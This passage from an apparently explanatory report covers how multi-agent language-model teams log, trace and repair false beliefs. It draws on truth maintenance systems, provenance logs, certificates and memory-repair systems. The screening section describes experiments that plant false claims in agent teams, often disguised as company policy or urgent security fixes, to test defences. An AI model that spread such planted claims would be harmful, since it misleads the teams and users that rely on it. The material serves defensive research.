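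Itkin also gives a rule for placing a limited number of correctors, which pull the agents they are assigned to towards verified evidence. A matrix M describes the connections between agents and the correction that each already receives. Column i of its inverse, M⁻¹uᵢ, lists the lasting errors across the team that a constant push on agent i would cause, where uᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The benefit of giving agent i a corrector of strength w is

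Δᵢ = w‖M⁻¹uᵢ‖² / (1 + w uᵢᵀM⁻¹uᵢ).

Under the greedy rule, the team computes Δᵢ for every agent without a corrector, gives a corrector to the agent with the highest value, adds w to that agent's diagonal entry in M, and repeats until no correctors are left. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction in the trace of M⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries), a measure of how far disturbances move the team. It doesn't guarantee the smallest average squared error, and the team has to check the dose limit separately. In a simulated network of 15 agents, placing eight correctors by this rule lowered the trace from 9.1 to 2.3, slightly lower than the 2.5 from random placement. Choosing the best-connected agents gave 2.9. Itkin has not tested the rule on language models.

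### Whether language models behave this way

In one of Itkin's experiments, agents running six models estimated eight numerical quantities. A program that knew the right answers computed the corrections, and the agents had instructions to follow them. When the program based its corrections on errors from five rounds earlier, the estimates swung from one side of the truth to the other in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 4% when it used current errors. This shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but the experimenter imposed the correction rule that makes the estimates swing.

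Itkin also tested three agents on 400 factual questions. The agents debated alongside four fixed wrong answers and received a verifier's comments either immediately or five rounds late. The results don't show whether the delay made the agents' errors more or less variable, largely because the agents often declined to answer. The experiments therefore don't establish that late verification destabilises ordinary factual checking.

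In the temperature example, the unit is either Fahrenheit or Celsius, so a belief about it can't overshoot the way an estimate can, but the numbers derived from it can. Suppose an agent corrects the alarm limit from 122 to 50, then receives a late message to convert the limit from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Converting it again would set the alarm to 10. The message "replace 122 with 50" avoids this, because an agent that finds 50 in the file has nothing to replace.

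## Belief logs that record where each claim came from

Once a skeptic or a check has exposed a false belief, the team has to find out where it came from, which agents have read it and what they concluded from it. A belief log is a shared store that records this information for every claim. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that current multi-agent systems give users and developers no reliable way to tell what changed an agent's belief or which source caused the change.

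### What an entry holds

| Field | Why a retraction needs it |
|---|---|
| Claim | With one statement per entry, the team can withdraw it without losing its neighbours |
| Author | The team can question this agent and check its other entries |
| Time | It shows which conclusions and actions came after the error |
| Source | A checker can go back to it, or deliberately choose a different one |
| Parents | These earlier entries, from which the author derived the claim, link an error to its consequences |
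| Status | "Unverified", "confirmed" or "withdrawn" tells a reader how far to rely on the claim |
| Last check | The date and method show whether anyone has tested the claim, and against what |
| Readers | These agents need to hear about a withdrawal |

Two recent designs cover most of these fields. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines a write to shared memory by its author, content, time, provenance and scope, where scope determines who may read it. Li and colleagues propose a record of a belief's strength, its uncertainty, its evidence, the reliability of its source and a score for how easily manipulation could shift it. Neither definition has a field for which agents have read an entry.

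Software that handles every read and write can fill in the author, time and readers automatically. But if an agent repeats a claim in a chat that the software doesn't log, the list of readers will omit the agents who saw it there.

In the temperature example, call the five agents A to E. By day 5 their log could look like this:

| Entry | Claim or action | Author, day | Source or parents | Readers |
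|---|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | The readings are in Fahrenheit | A, day 1 | The sensor document | B, C, D, E |
| b1 | The machine runs at 21 °C | B, day 1 | b0 and the mean reading of 70 | C, E |
| b2 | No extra cooling is needed | C, day 2 | b1 and the 50 °C limit | E |
| b3 | Sensor 4 is faulty | D, day 2 | Either b0 and the reading of 30, or the maintenance report | B |
| Alarm file | Alarm set to 122 | D, day 3 | b0 and the 50 °C limit | None |
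| Email | Cooling order cancelled | E, day 4 | b2 | The supplier |

All four beliefs have the status "unverified" and an empty last-check field. The log includes the alarm edit and the email because agents retracting a belief have to find them too. The entry for b3 needs the word "either" because a plain list of three parents would not show whether b3 depends on all of them or could still hold without b0.

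Suppose a reading from a hand-held thermometer reveals the error on day 6. The team changes the status of b0 to "withdrawn", adds the date and the reading, and keeps the entry with its links.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Computer scientists worked out in the 1970s how a program can use such links to update its beliefs. In *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) summarised a system that he published in full in 1979. The system attaches justifications to each belief. When one belief changes, it rechecks whether every belief that depends on it is still supported but, despite the system's name, does not check whether those beliefs are true.

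A belief is "in" if it has at least one valid justification, and "out" if it has none. Each justification has two lists. It is valid when everything on its in-list is in and everything on its out-list is out. The out-list holds exceptions, so a program can accept a claim until it learns of a reason not to. The temperature team's justifications would be:

| Belief | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
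| b0 | The document gives Fahrenheit | The document is out of date |
| b1 | b0; the mean reading is 70 | Empty |
| b2 | b1; the limit is 50 °C | Empty |
| b3, first justification | b0; sensor 4 shows 30 | Empty |
| b3, second justification | The maintenance report lists a broken cable | Empty |

On day 6, an agent adds the belief "the readings are in Celsius", with the thermometer reading as its justification, and marks it as contradicting b0. The program traces the contradiction back to its assumptions, which in this system are beliefs that hold only because some exception is out. Here the only assumption is b0, so the program brings in the exception "the document is out of date". The justification for b0 is now invalid, and the update runs as follows:

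1. The program suspends b0 and every belief whose current support leads back to it. These are b1, b2 and, if the program had been using its first justification, b3.
2. It looks for a suspended belief with a justification that depends only on beliefs still in. The maintenance report is in, so b3 comes back in and the program records the report as its support.
3. It repeats the search. b0 has no valid justification, b1 needs b0, and b2 needs b1, so none of them can return.
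4. It marks b0, b1 and b2 as out.

"Out" means only that the program has no reason to accept a belief. After the program marks b1 as out, an agent still has to derive from the new unit that the machine runs at 70 °C and log that as a new belief. The old justifications stay in the log, so if the thermometer turned out to be broken and the document correct, the program could bring b0, b1 and b2 back without any agent repeating the work.

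The program also cannot weigh evidence. If the thermometer reading had its own exception, such as "the thermometer is broken", the contradiction would trace back to two assumptions, and the program could retract the wrong one. When the choice affects an alarm, a person or an agent with access to more evidence should make it.

### Why circular support has to be excluded

Suppose agent C reads b1 on day 2, thinks that 21 °C is a plausible temperature for the hall, and logs b1 as a further reason to believe b0. Now b0 and b1 support each other. When the document loses its authority on day 6, a simple program checks whether each belief still has a parent that is in. Both do, so the error survives although no evidence for it remains.

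The justifications are satisfied whether both beliefs are marked "in" or both are marked "out", so they can't determine on their own which marking is right. Doyle's system therefore also requires support to be well-founded, meaning that it leads back to something outside the circle. The procedure above meets this requirement because it suspends b0 and b1 together and readmits a belief only if beliefs that are already "in" support it, so neither b0 nor b1 can be the first to return.

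Agents that treat one another's notes as corroboration can easily create circles of claims that support one another. A circle may span many entries by several authors, so nobody would notice it from reading a single entry.

### De Kleer's labels

Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, found this too restrictive for work such as diagnosing faulty circuits, where an engineer wants to compare several explanations. De Kleer's system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it, any one of which is enough.

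For the temperature team, let D be the assumption that the document is right, R that the maintenance report is right, and T that the thermometer is right. The program treats the numbers the sensors show as given. To label a belief, it combines the assumptions that the parents depend on for each justification. It then drops any set that is known to be contradictory or that contains a smaller sufficient set. The justifications for b3 give the sets {D} and {R}.

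| Belief | Label | Follows from T and R together? |
|---|---|---|
| b0, the readings are in Fahrenheit | {D} | No |
| b1, the machine runs at 21 °C | {D} | No |
| b2, no extra cooling is needed | {D} | No |
| b3, sensor 4 is faulty | {D}, {R} | Yes, through {R} |
| The readings are in Celsius | {T} | Yes |
| The machine runs at 70 °C | {T} | Yes |

The program records {D, T} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. This rules out conclusions that need both D and T but keeps those that need only one. While the dispute is open, an agent can check what follows from each assumption. If D holds, the team can do without the cooling equipment, and if T holds, the alarm is set dangerously high. Once the team rejects D, the program deletes every set containing D from the labels, which leaves b0, b1 and b2 with empty labels and b3 with {R}.

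Labels make it quick to see whether a belief depends on a given assumption, but they can grow long. There are up to 2ⁿ combinations of n assumptions, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions, although the program avoids listing them all. De Kleer notes that his system suits tasks that call for all solutions, and that a conventional one suits tasks that call for only one. An agent team usually needs one working picture of its project, so Doyle's approach is the more natural default, with labels for the few assumptions that are both disputed and important.

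Both systems rely on the reasoning program to report every inference and everything the inference used. They also treat statements as symbols, so "The machine runs at 21 °C" and "the machine is at room temperature" are unrelated entries unless someone links them. The programs of the time used explicit rules, so they could report their inferences completely. A language model reasons in free text and may draw a conclusion from a note without mentioning the note. The update procedure is still sound for a team of language models, but missing or wrong links in the log can make its results wrong.

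### Screening messages against the log

The screening layer by Xie and colleagues uses a log to stop false claims before they spread. It sits between the agents and intercepts each message, without changing who talks to whom:

1. A language model splits the message into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one by one.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with the confirmed claims in the log. A claim that follows from them is green, one that contradicts them is red, and any other is yellow.
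3. Yellow claims go through one of three policies. The fast policy forwards them with a warning that they are uncertain. The balanced policy verifies only those from influential agents, such as the ones that summarise or make decisions. The strict policy verifies them all.
4. Verification combines a search for outside evidence with a verdict from a language model. A claim that passes becomes green, a claim that fails becomes red, and an unresolved claim stays yellow.
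5. If any claim is red, the layer holds the message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. Otherwise it releases the message and updates the log.

The layer limits the number of rewrites so that a dispute cannot block work forever. When it reaches the limit, it leaves out any claims still marked red and forwards the yellow ones with a stronger warning.

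Xie and colleagues planted false claims in teams built with three frameworks and compared the layer with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. They also tried AGrail, a guard that accepts or replaces whole messages. Each row of the table shows averages across 1,080 runs.

| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per successful run |
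|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Screening, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Screening, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Screening, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

AGrail's row shows why the third column matters, since a guard can keep a false claim out of the product by stopping the team from finishing it. Moving from the fast policy to the strict one nearly triples the cost for a gain of five percentage points.

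Self-reflection appears to use few tokens partly because the last column counts only successful runs. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, each success takes about 40,000 tokens with self-reflection and 24,000 with fast screening. A team that reran failed runs would also have to know which ones had failed.

The averages probably exaggerate the layer's advantage against honest mistakes, because in two-thirds of the runs the researchers disguised the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix. Self-reflection kept only 6% of products clean against disguised claims, compared with 86% for fast screening. When the claim was plainly worded, the figures were 85% and 97%.

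### Detection without blocking

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict version one at a time.

| Version | Final product free of the false claim | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |
| Without blocking | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| Without comparison and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |

Without blocking, the layer still split, compared and verified the claims, and it used almost five times as many tokens as a team with no defence. This made practically no difference to the product, because messages still went out even when an entry was marked "contradicted". The 40.0% result for the version without splitting is only a rough guide, because it varied so much between runs.

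Even the complete layer may only slow an error down. When the researchers fitted their spreading model to teams built with the AutoGen framework, fast screening lowered the passing-on rate β from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 76% to 17%. But the fitted recovery rate was zero. With these values, the number of agents holding the claim would still grow by about 15% per round at first and double in about five rounds. The runs were too short to test this, but a team that works for days has many more rounds in which an error can spread.

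The comparison with confirmed claims can also go wrong. On a set of claims labelled by people, the small model wrongly marked 2.3% of the unsupported claims green. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, was more accurate overall (78.8% against 71.2%) but marked 20.5% of the unsupported claims green. These errors matter more than others because the layer adds green claims to the confirmed ones and judges later messages by them. The set was probably small, since the percentages fit 52 claims, in which case the small model's 2.3% is a single mistake.

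In the temperature example, nothing in the log concerns the unit on day 1, so b0 is yellow. The fast policy would pass it on with a warning. The strict policy would look for evidence, and if its collection included the outdated document, it could confirm b0. The layer would then block an agent's correction, "the readings are in Celsius", because it contradicts a confirmed claim. A team that uses such a layer therefore needs a way to reopen confirmed claims, and should send a blocked message that cites new evidence to a checker instead of back to its author.

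A team without a screening layer can still run the same steps on its old messages to reconstruct who introduced a claim and how it spread, although by then it is too late to block anything.

### Lost origins and missing links

Margalit and colleagues use the term "provenance collapse" for entries that nobody can trace to an origin. They tested their own commercial memory service, MemClaw, on 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry named its parent. A program traced all 50 chains from the last entry back to the first, with the right author at every step. Each step took about 0.3 seconds.

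The test program wrote every link itself, so this shows that the service preserves links but doesn't show whether agents would supply them. The complete result also required writing slowly, because the service accepts at most ten writes per second from a customer. In earlier runs it had rejected some entries in the middle of chains, which cut off the rest. An agent should therefore confirm that a write succeeded before anyone builds on it.

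### Conflicting entries

When an agent logs a correction, the old entry may remain active beside it, and later readers have no principled way to choose between them. MemClaw has a detector that marks the older entry as outdated if the two give different values for the same property of the same thing. In tests by Margalit and colleagues, it did so in all 90 cases where MemClaw had accepted both entries.

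In the other 110 cases, MemClaw had accepted at most one of the two entries. It first runs a filter that rejects near-duplicates, which removed 206 of 400 entries before the detector could compare them. A correction often differs from the error by a single word, so the filter could reject "The readings are in Celsius" because it resembles "The readings are in Fahrenheit". The researchers attribute some of the rejections to repetitive wording in their test material, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use. They suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates whenever an entry states its subject, property and value separately.

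Preferring the newer entry is risky. If an agent opened the outdated document on day 8 and logged b0 again, the false entry would be the newer one. An entry's status and evidence should count for more than its date.

### Stated reasons that are not the real ones

An agent may name a parent that had no influence on its conclusion, or leave out the one that did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, distinguish links by how they came into the record:

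- The software logs a link as it happens, for example when an agent opens an entry. Such links are reliable, but they show only that the agent had the entry, not that it mattered.
- A person or a model infers a link afterwards, for example by running the step again without the entry and seeing whether the result changes.
- The agent declares a link itself, for example by citing a source. This is the weakest kind, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

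If agent C declares only the 50 °C limit as the parent of b2, a retraction search starting from b0 will miss b2. If the software instead lists everything C had read, the search will find b2 along with many entries unrelated to the unit. A log can keep both kinds of link and label each one.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. A false note can cause an action without giving any good reason for it, so a log that records only evidence would leave the action out. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests a complete chain of provenance. They also found no reported protection against later changes to the record in the systems they reviewed, so an auditor who doesn't control the log has to trust whoever does.

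### Privacy, delay and cost

A log that everyone can search may expose information that some agents should not see. Margalit and colleagues searched MemClaw for entries outside the searching agent's group, and the service returned them in 72 of 164 attempts. An agent with low privileges could also open another group's entry directly if it had the entry's identifier. The company fixed this second flaw the next day, and in a new test all 36 attempts to open entries this way failed.

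Retraction adds to the conflict between sharing information and restricting access to it. An agent that has used a claim needs to know when that claim is withdrawn, even if the agent isn't allowed to see the source. A log could show the claim's identifier and status to every agent that has used it, while restricting access to the evidence.

Li and colleagues warn that when a log covers people, estimating how easily a user's beliefs can shift threatens mental privacy, and that whoever runs the system could use the estimates to influence people. They also warn that automatic filters can block legitimate statements, for example by misjudging a dialect. Their prototype wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases, but its tests concerned deliberate deception and attacks, not honest errors within a team. A team that is retracting a claim about a sensor can leave out the estimates of how easily users'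 beliefs shift.

Logging also slows the work. In the contradiction tests, half of MemClaw's successful writes took more than 1.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% took over 19 seconds. Wang and colleagues observe that tracing individual words or passages gives the most detail but adds the most overhead, and they recommend matching the detail to the risk. The temperature team could keep full entries for claims that other agents rely on or that lead to an action, such as the unit of the readings, which would meet both conditions on day 1.

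## Finding and repairing what was built on the error

A belief log can show which conclusions agents derived from a withdrawn claim. The team still has to work out which of those conclusions are wrong and replace the ones it needs, while keeping agents from using any of them in the meantime. It risks leaving errors in place if it repairs too little, and losing sound work that it then has to redo if it repairs too much.

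### Why correcting the source is not enough

In the supply-chain experiment by Chae and colleagues, a stale conclusion left in memory lowered the assistant's accuracy from 99.6% to 90.7%, even though the researchers had corrected its source. In each of 50 episodes, the assistant used facts such as whether a port was open to answer questions such as whether a project was ready to launch, under rules like "at least two of these four facts hold". Later questions required combining earlier answers.

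The longer the researchers waited before auditing a fact, the more damage an error did. When the assistant ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, correcting only the source after 20 steps left 0.22 more wrong answers per episode than also repairing the conclusions drawn from it. The difference was 0.14 when the assistant ran on DeepSeek Flash. These estimates are rough because they come from 25 episodes.

Stored conclusions reduced accuracy only when the correction made them wrong. In a separate test with chains of lookups from a public benchmark, the assistant stored an intermediate answer and then received an update. When the update invalidated that answer, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 55.3% of the time with the old answer in memory, compared with 92.1% if it had never stored one. When the answer was still valid, storing it made no difference.

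An agent may also never see the correction and the conclusion together. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that published software and remembered which packages had passed verification. Long after a check, a user might mention that someone had revoked a signing key. The notice named only the key, and the later request to publish named only a package that depended on the key through several other components. When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the packages and other objects that had become invalid in this way, even though every record in its memory had been true when the agent wrote it.

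### Derived, changed and stale conclusions

Chae and colleagues separate three sets of conclusions that a correction might affect:

- Structural descendants are all the conclusions that depended on the source when the agent formed them, directly or through other conclusions.
- Update-sensitive descendants are those whose correct answer changes when the source is corrected.
- Stale descendants are those whose stored answer is wrong after the correction.

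If agents never made mistakes of their own, the update-sensitive and stale sets would be the same. In the temperature example, withdrawing b0 (the readings are in Fahrenheit) changes the correct answers for b1 (the machine's temperature) and b2 (whether it needs more cooling), and both are stale. The belief b3 (sensor 4 is faulty) is a structural descendant of b0 but is in neither set, because the maintenance report still supports it.

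If an agent made a mistake of its own, the stored answers that need repair can differ from the answers that the correction changes. Suppose an agent misread b1 on day 2 and stored "extra cooling is needed". The correct inference from b1 changes on day 6, but the stored answer is already right and needs no repair. Or suppose an agent overlooked both reasons to distrust sensor 4 and stored "sensor 4 works". The right answer is "faulty" before and after the correction, yet the stored answer needs repair.

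DeepSeek Flash made no such mistakes in the main comparison. Of 2,630 pairs of a corrected fact and a conclusion derived from it, 682 were update-sensitive, and the same 682 were stale. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the two sets differed in 35 pairs. In this setting, a team that redid every structural descendant would do about four times as much work as a team that could tell in advance which ones were stale.

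### Certificates

A certificate is a set of parents whose values are enough to force a conclusion, whatever the values of the other parents. For example, b3 might use the rule that sensor 4 is faulty if its reading is absurd in the assumed unit or if the maintenance report lists a broken cable.

| Absurd reading | Broken cable in the report | Sensor 4 | Smallest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faulty | Either reason alone |
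| Yes | No | Faulty | The reading |
| No | Yes | Faulty | The report |
| No | No | Not shown to be faulty | Both together |

On day 2 both reasons appear to hold. If the log links b3 only to the report, a search that starts from b0 skips b3, which is harmless because b3 still follows from the report. If the log links b3 only to the reading, the search finds b3 and an agent works it out again, which wastes some effort but gives the same result.

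The log should include parents that are not decisive individually. In the first row, either reason could fail without changing the conclusion, so a log of only decisive parents would contain no links. If both reasons later proved wrong, no search would find b3.

Chae and colleagues had a language model choose the links. They gave it each conclusion, the rule and the items in memory, and it listed the items that materially supported the conclusion. They compared its links with several alternatives, including the same number of random links with the same share correct. The table averages results over chains of one to five levels of conclusions, and its ranges cover the two models that ran the assistant.

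| Links in the log | Share of true links recorded | Stale conclusions found | Conclusions redone per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parents | 100% | 100% | 8.2 |
| Chosen by a model | 69% | 98–100% | 5.9–6.0 |
| Random, matched to the model's | 69% | 66–68% | 6.2–6.3 |
| Individually decisive parents only | 42–43% | 83–85% | 3.3 |

At five levels, the model's links led to only about half of all structural descendants but to 95% to 100% of the stale ones. They led to most of the stale ones because they nearly always included a certificate, which the random links often lacked. A log's completeness is therefore a poor measure of how well it supports repair, since two logs that each miss 31% of the links can leave behind very different numbers of errors.

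### When certificates guarantee a consistent memory

Chae and colleagues prove that a log with certificates is enough to keep a store consistent through any sequence of corrections, provided that:

1. the dependencies and the rules for drawing conclusions stay fixed, and each rule gives one definite answer;
2. the agent works out each conclusion correctly from the parents as they stand in memory at the time;
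3. the recorded links for each conclusion include a certificate;
4. after each correction, the system withdraws everything it can reach through recorded links and works it out again in order, using the current values of all the parents, including those without a recorded link, and records new certificates.

After each correction, every stored conclusion agrees with the source facts in memory. The proof relies on the fact that if a search does not reach a conclusion, nothing in that conclusion's certificate has changed, so the certificate still forces the same answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the source facts are true, so a conclusion can stay false until someone has corrected every wrong fact behind it.

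The second and third conditions nearly held in the experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out 99% of its conclusions correctly, and DeepSeek Flash worked out all of its conclusions correctly. The model's links omitted a certificate for five of more than 4,100 correct conclusions, and none of these omissions caused a missed repair.

The fourth condition is harder to meet in a real project. In the experiment, each question came with a rule that listed the facts it needed, so the assistant could find parents missing from the log. An agent repairing a free-text conclusion from an incomplete list may not know what else to read. When the researchers randomly withheld a quarter of the required facts, the assistant gave 1.5 to 1.8 wrong final answers per episode even with complete links, compared with at most 0.04 when it received all the facts.

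Selective links also save less than the table suggests. Over a full run, they reduced the number of conclusions redone per episode from 10.8 to 6.0, which saved about 2,100 to 2,500 tokens, but having DeepSeek Flash choose the links used more than 100,000 tokens. Software could record links in under two milliseconds per episode. For short calculations like these, logging every parent automatically and redoing everything uses fewer tokens. Selective links are more useful when redoing a conclusion means repeating a long simulation or a laboratory test.

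They also save little when every parent is essential. In the public lookup chains, 94% to 100% of the intermediate answers that depended on an updated fact changed. Every parent is also essential in the chain from b0 to b1 to b2, because converting a reading requires knowing its unit.

An agent that is unsure whether to record a link should usually record it. When Chae and colleagues removed a random 10% of links from a complete log, repair found only 85% of the stale conclusions, and when they removed 25%, it found about 60%. When they added false links instead, repair still found every stale conclusion, though in the worst case it redid 18.1 conclusions per episode instead of 10.0.

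### Deciding whether a conclusion still stands

Before withdrawing a claim or plan built on the error, a repair program can check whether other evidence supports it. The method that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* keeps a claim or plan if at least one piece of its evidence is unaffected by the error. On 150 test cases, this method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. But when an agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure recurred in 26.6% of cases with their method, compared with 12.1% with the language model's judgment. They attribute the higher recurrence to redoing only the steps that the current answer needs.

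One unaffected piece of evidence is enough for an either-or conclusion but not for one that needs all its parents. When Chae and colleagues adapted this check to their own experiment, it kept every stale conclusion, because each one still had at least one untouched parent. The original method was designed for independent pieces of evidence, so this is a test outside its intended use, but agents' notes often don't show which kind of conclusion they contain. The difference matters for the temperature team:

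| Rule after withdrawing b0 | b1, "the machine runs at 21 °C" | b2, "no extra cooling is needed" | b3, "sensor 4 is faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all descendants | Kept, wrong | Kept, wrong | Kept, right |
| Withdraw all descendants | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Withdrawn, although right |
| Keep if any parent is unaffected | Kept, wrong, because the mean reading is unaffected | Kept, wrong, because the 50 °C limit is unaffected | Kept, right |
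| Keep if the unaffected parents are sufficient | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Kept, right |

Like truth maintenance, the last rule gives the right result for all three beliefs, but it requires the log to record which parents together are enough to support a belief.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateGraph, a system that uses a language model to recover this information from old conversations. For each possible link between a premise and a conclusion, StateGraph checks whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise failed and all other evidence stayed the same. If it would not, the link is strict. If the premise contributes but the conclusion could hold without it, the link is weak. When a premise fails and no independent support remains, StateGraph withdraws the conclusion if the link was strict and marks it as uncertain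 if the link was weak. Because StateGraph keeps weak links, it would still detect a failure of both reasons for b3, which a log of only individually decisive parents would miss.

StateGraph identified the conclusions affected by a change more accurately than the researchers' own version of CUPMem, an earlier system. On a score that penalizes both missed conclusions and false alarms, it led by 6.9 points for conclusions one step from the change and by 26.0 points for those three or more steps away. It also used about a seventh as many tokens. The benchmark had only 50 cases, all written by the researchers who designed StateGraph.

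### MemoRepair, step by step

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a complete repair procedure for agents' stored material, including summaries, saved tool results and learned procedures. It starts when someone deletes or corrects a source, or when a software tool changes in a way that makes old instructions invalid. The program then works as follows:

1. It follows the links from the source to everything that agents produced with its help. Links that show only a similar topic don't count.
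2. It withdraws all of these items at once, before it repairs any of them, so that no agent can use them during the repair.
3. It decides how to replace each descendant. It can rerun a calculation, have a model write a new summary from the remaining sources, or retrain a skill stored in a model's weights. If none of these is possible, it removes the item permanently.
4. It estimates the value and cost of each replacement and notes which other replacements must exist first.
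5. It selects the replacements that are worth making.
6. It builds them in order, so that each is based on repaired material.
7. It validates each replacement, for example by running a procedure in an isolated environment, and republishes those that pass. A replacement that fails stays withdrawn, along with anything that needs it.

Withdrawing everything first keeps stale material away from other agents but temporarily makes true beliefs such as b3 unavailable. Without this step, the repair took about half as long, but all the affected items stayed in use until it finished.

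Validation needs several kinds of check. When the program checked only the format of replacements, the false-pass rate was 88.6%. The rate was 29.8% when it checked only how they performed on tasks, and zero in these tests when it ran the complete set of checks. A replacement that passes can still be wrong in a situation that no check covers.

This procedure repairs memory but doesn't address actions that agents have already taken. The system in *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces dependencies through both. It revokes beliefs derived from the false one, sets affected summaries aside for rebuilding, and records whether each dependent action can be offset or has had an irreversible effect.

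### Choosing what to restore

For each item i, let wᵢ be the value of having a replacement and cᵢ the cost of making it. Let xᵢ be 1 if the program makes the replacement and 0 if it does not. The program maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ,

where λ sets how much value a unit of cost must bring. If item i needs item j, the program can select i only if it also selects j, so xᵢ ≤ xⱼ.

Suppose the temperature team withdraws b1, b2 and b3, and each would cost 10 units to replace. A new b2 needs a new b1. Replacing b3 would involve asking the author of the maintenance report whether it relied on b0. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.3 in their main experiments. With invented values, this gives:

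| Item | Value | Cost | Net value, w − 0.3c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1, the machine's temperature | 2 | 10 | −1 |
| b2, whether it needs more cooling | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| b3, whether sensor 4 is faulty | 1 | 10 | −2 |

A program that evaluated each item separately would reject b1 and so lose b2 as well, even though together they have a net value of 2, the best possible result.

The program finds this selection by computing a minimum cut in a network. An arrow runs from a starting point to each item with positive net value, and from each item with negative net value to an end point, with capacity equal to the size of that net value. Here an arrow of capacity 3 runs from the start to b2, an arrow of capacity 1 runs from b1 to the end, and an arrow of capacity 2 runs from b3 to the end. An arrow of unlimited capacity runs from b2 to b1 because b2 needs b1.

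A cut divides the items into two groups. The program replaces the items on the start's side, and those on the end's side stay withdrawn. The size of the cut is the total capacity of the arrows that cross from the start's side to the end's side.

| Items replaced | Net value | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| b1 | −1 | 4 |
| b3 | −2 | 5 |
| b1 and b2 | 2 | 1 |
| b1 and b3 | −3 | 6 |
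| All three | 0 | 3 |
| b2 without b1 | Not allowed | Unlimited |

In every permitted row, the net value is 3 minus the size of the cut, so the smallest cut gives the best selection. Listing the options is easy for three items, but 30 items have more than a billion combinations. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut without trying every combination.

With these values the program leaves b3 withdrawn, even though b3 is true. The team could avoid this by checking for sufficient support before it withdraws anything, or by giving b3 a higher value if other work depends on it. The selection matters only when some items aren't worth replacing. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, with equal values and λ at 0.3, the same rule selected all 2,659 candidates.

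### How much MemoRepair restored

Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure on ToolBench, which contains records of agents using software tools, and MemoryArena, which contains long tasks that depend on earlier sessions. The table shows the share of replaceable items that returned to use after validation, excluding items the program had already marked for permanent removal.

| Test and type of change | Restored by attempting every repair | Restored by MemoRepair | MemoRepair's cost relative to attempting every repair |
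|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 57% |
| ToolBench, tool change | 38.7% | 36.5% | 66% |
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 61% |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 76% |
| MemoryArena, tool change | 18.4% | 17.0% | 64% |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 62% |

MemoRepair restored 91% to 94% as many items as the exhaustive method, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But even the exhaustive method always restored fewer than half of the items. It did worst after deletions in MemoryArena, where most replacements would have needed the deleted source as an input. A team that withdraws an important belief should expect gaps in its memory and tell its agents about them.

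Such gaps can do harm too. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, withdrawing all descendants without replacing them removed mostly correct conclusions. It led to 0.71 wrong final answers per episode for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 0.53 when nobody repaired anything, and 0.65 compared with 0.47 for DeepSeek Flash. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so withdrawal alone may not be worse than doing nothing, but it was clearly no substitute for repair.

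### Why the log has to be complete

MemoRepair left no affected item in use. Zhao and colleagues also tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, none of which traces the consequences of a change. In those systems, agents could still access 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items after a change, and 92.4% to 99.7% of later actions used invalidated information.

The zero for MemoRepair follows from its design, since any method that withdraws every descendant would achieve it. It also depends on complete provenance, which the researchers supplied. When they removed links at random, affected items stayed in use:

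| Links missing from the log | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

One missing link can hide everything derived through it. The figures are roughly what we would expect if finding an item depended on about 19 links, each with a 1% chance of being missing, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is about 17%. Agents that declare their own sources will probably miss more than 1% of them, so a working team should expect some exposure.

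Tether, the system proposed in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, shows the same weakness when agents have to record the links from conversation. Tether stores the exact versions that each verification result depends on. Whenever an agent reads a result, the software checks whether anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, and shows the result as unsettled if so. When users stated the dependencies in the same session as the verification, the agent published only 0.3% of the objects with upstream failures, and it ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. When users stated them in a different session, the share published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The best time to record what a conclusion depends on is therefore when the agent reaches that conclusion.

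### Noticing a change and repairing it

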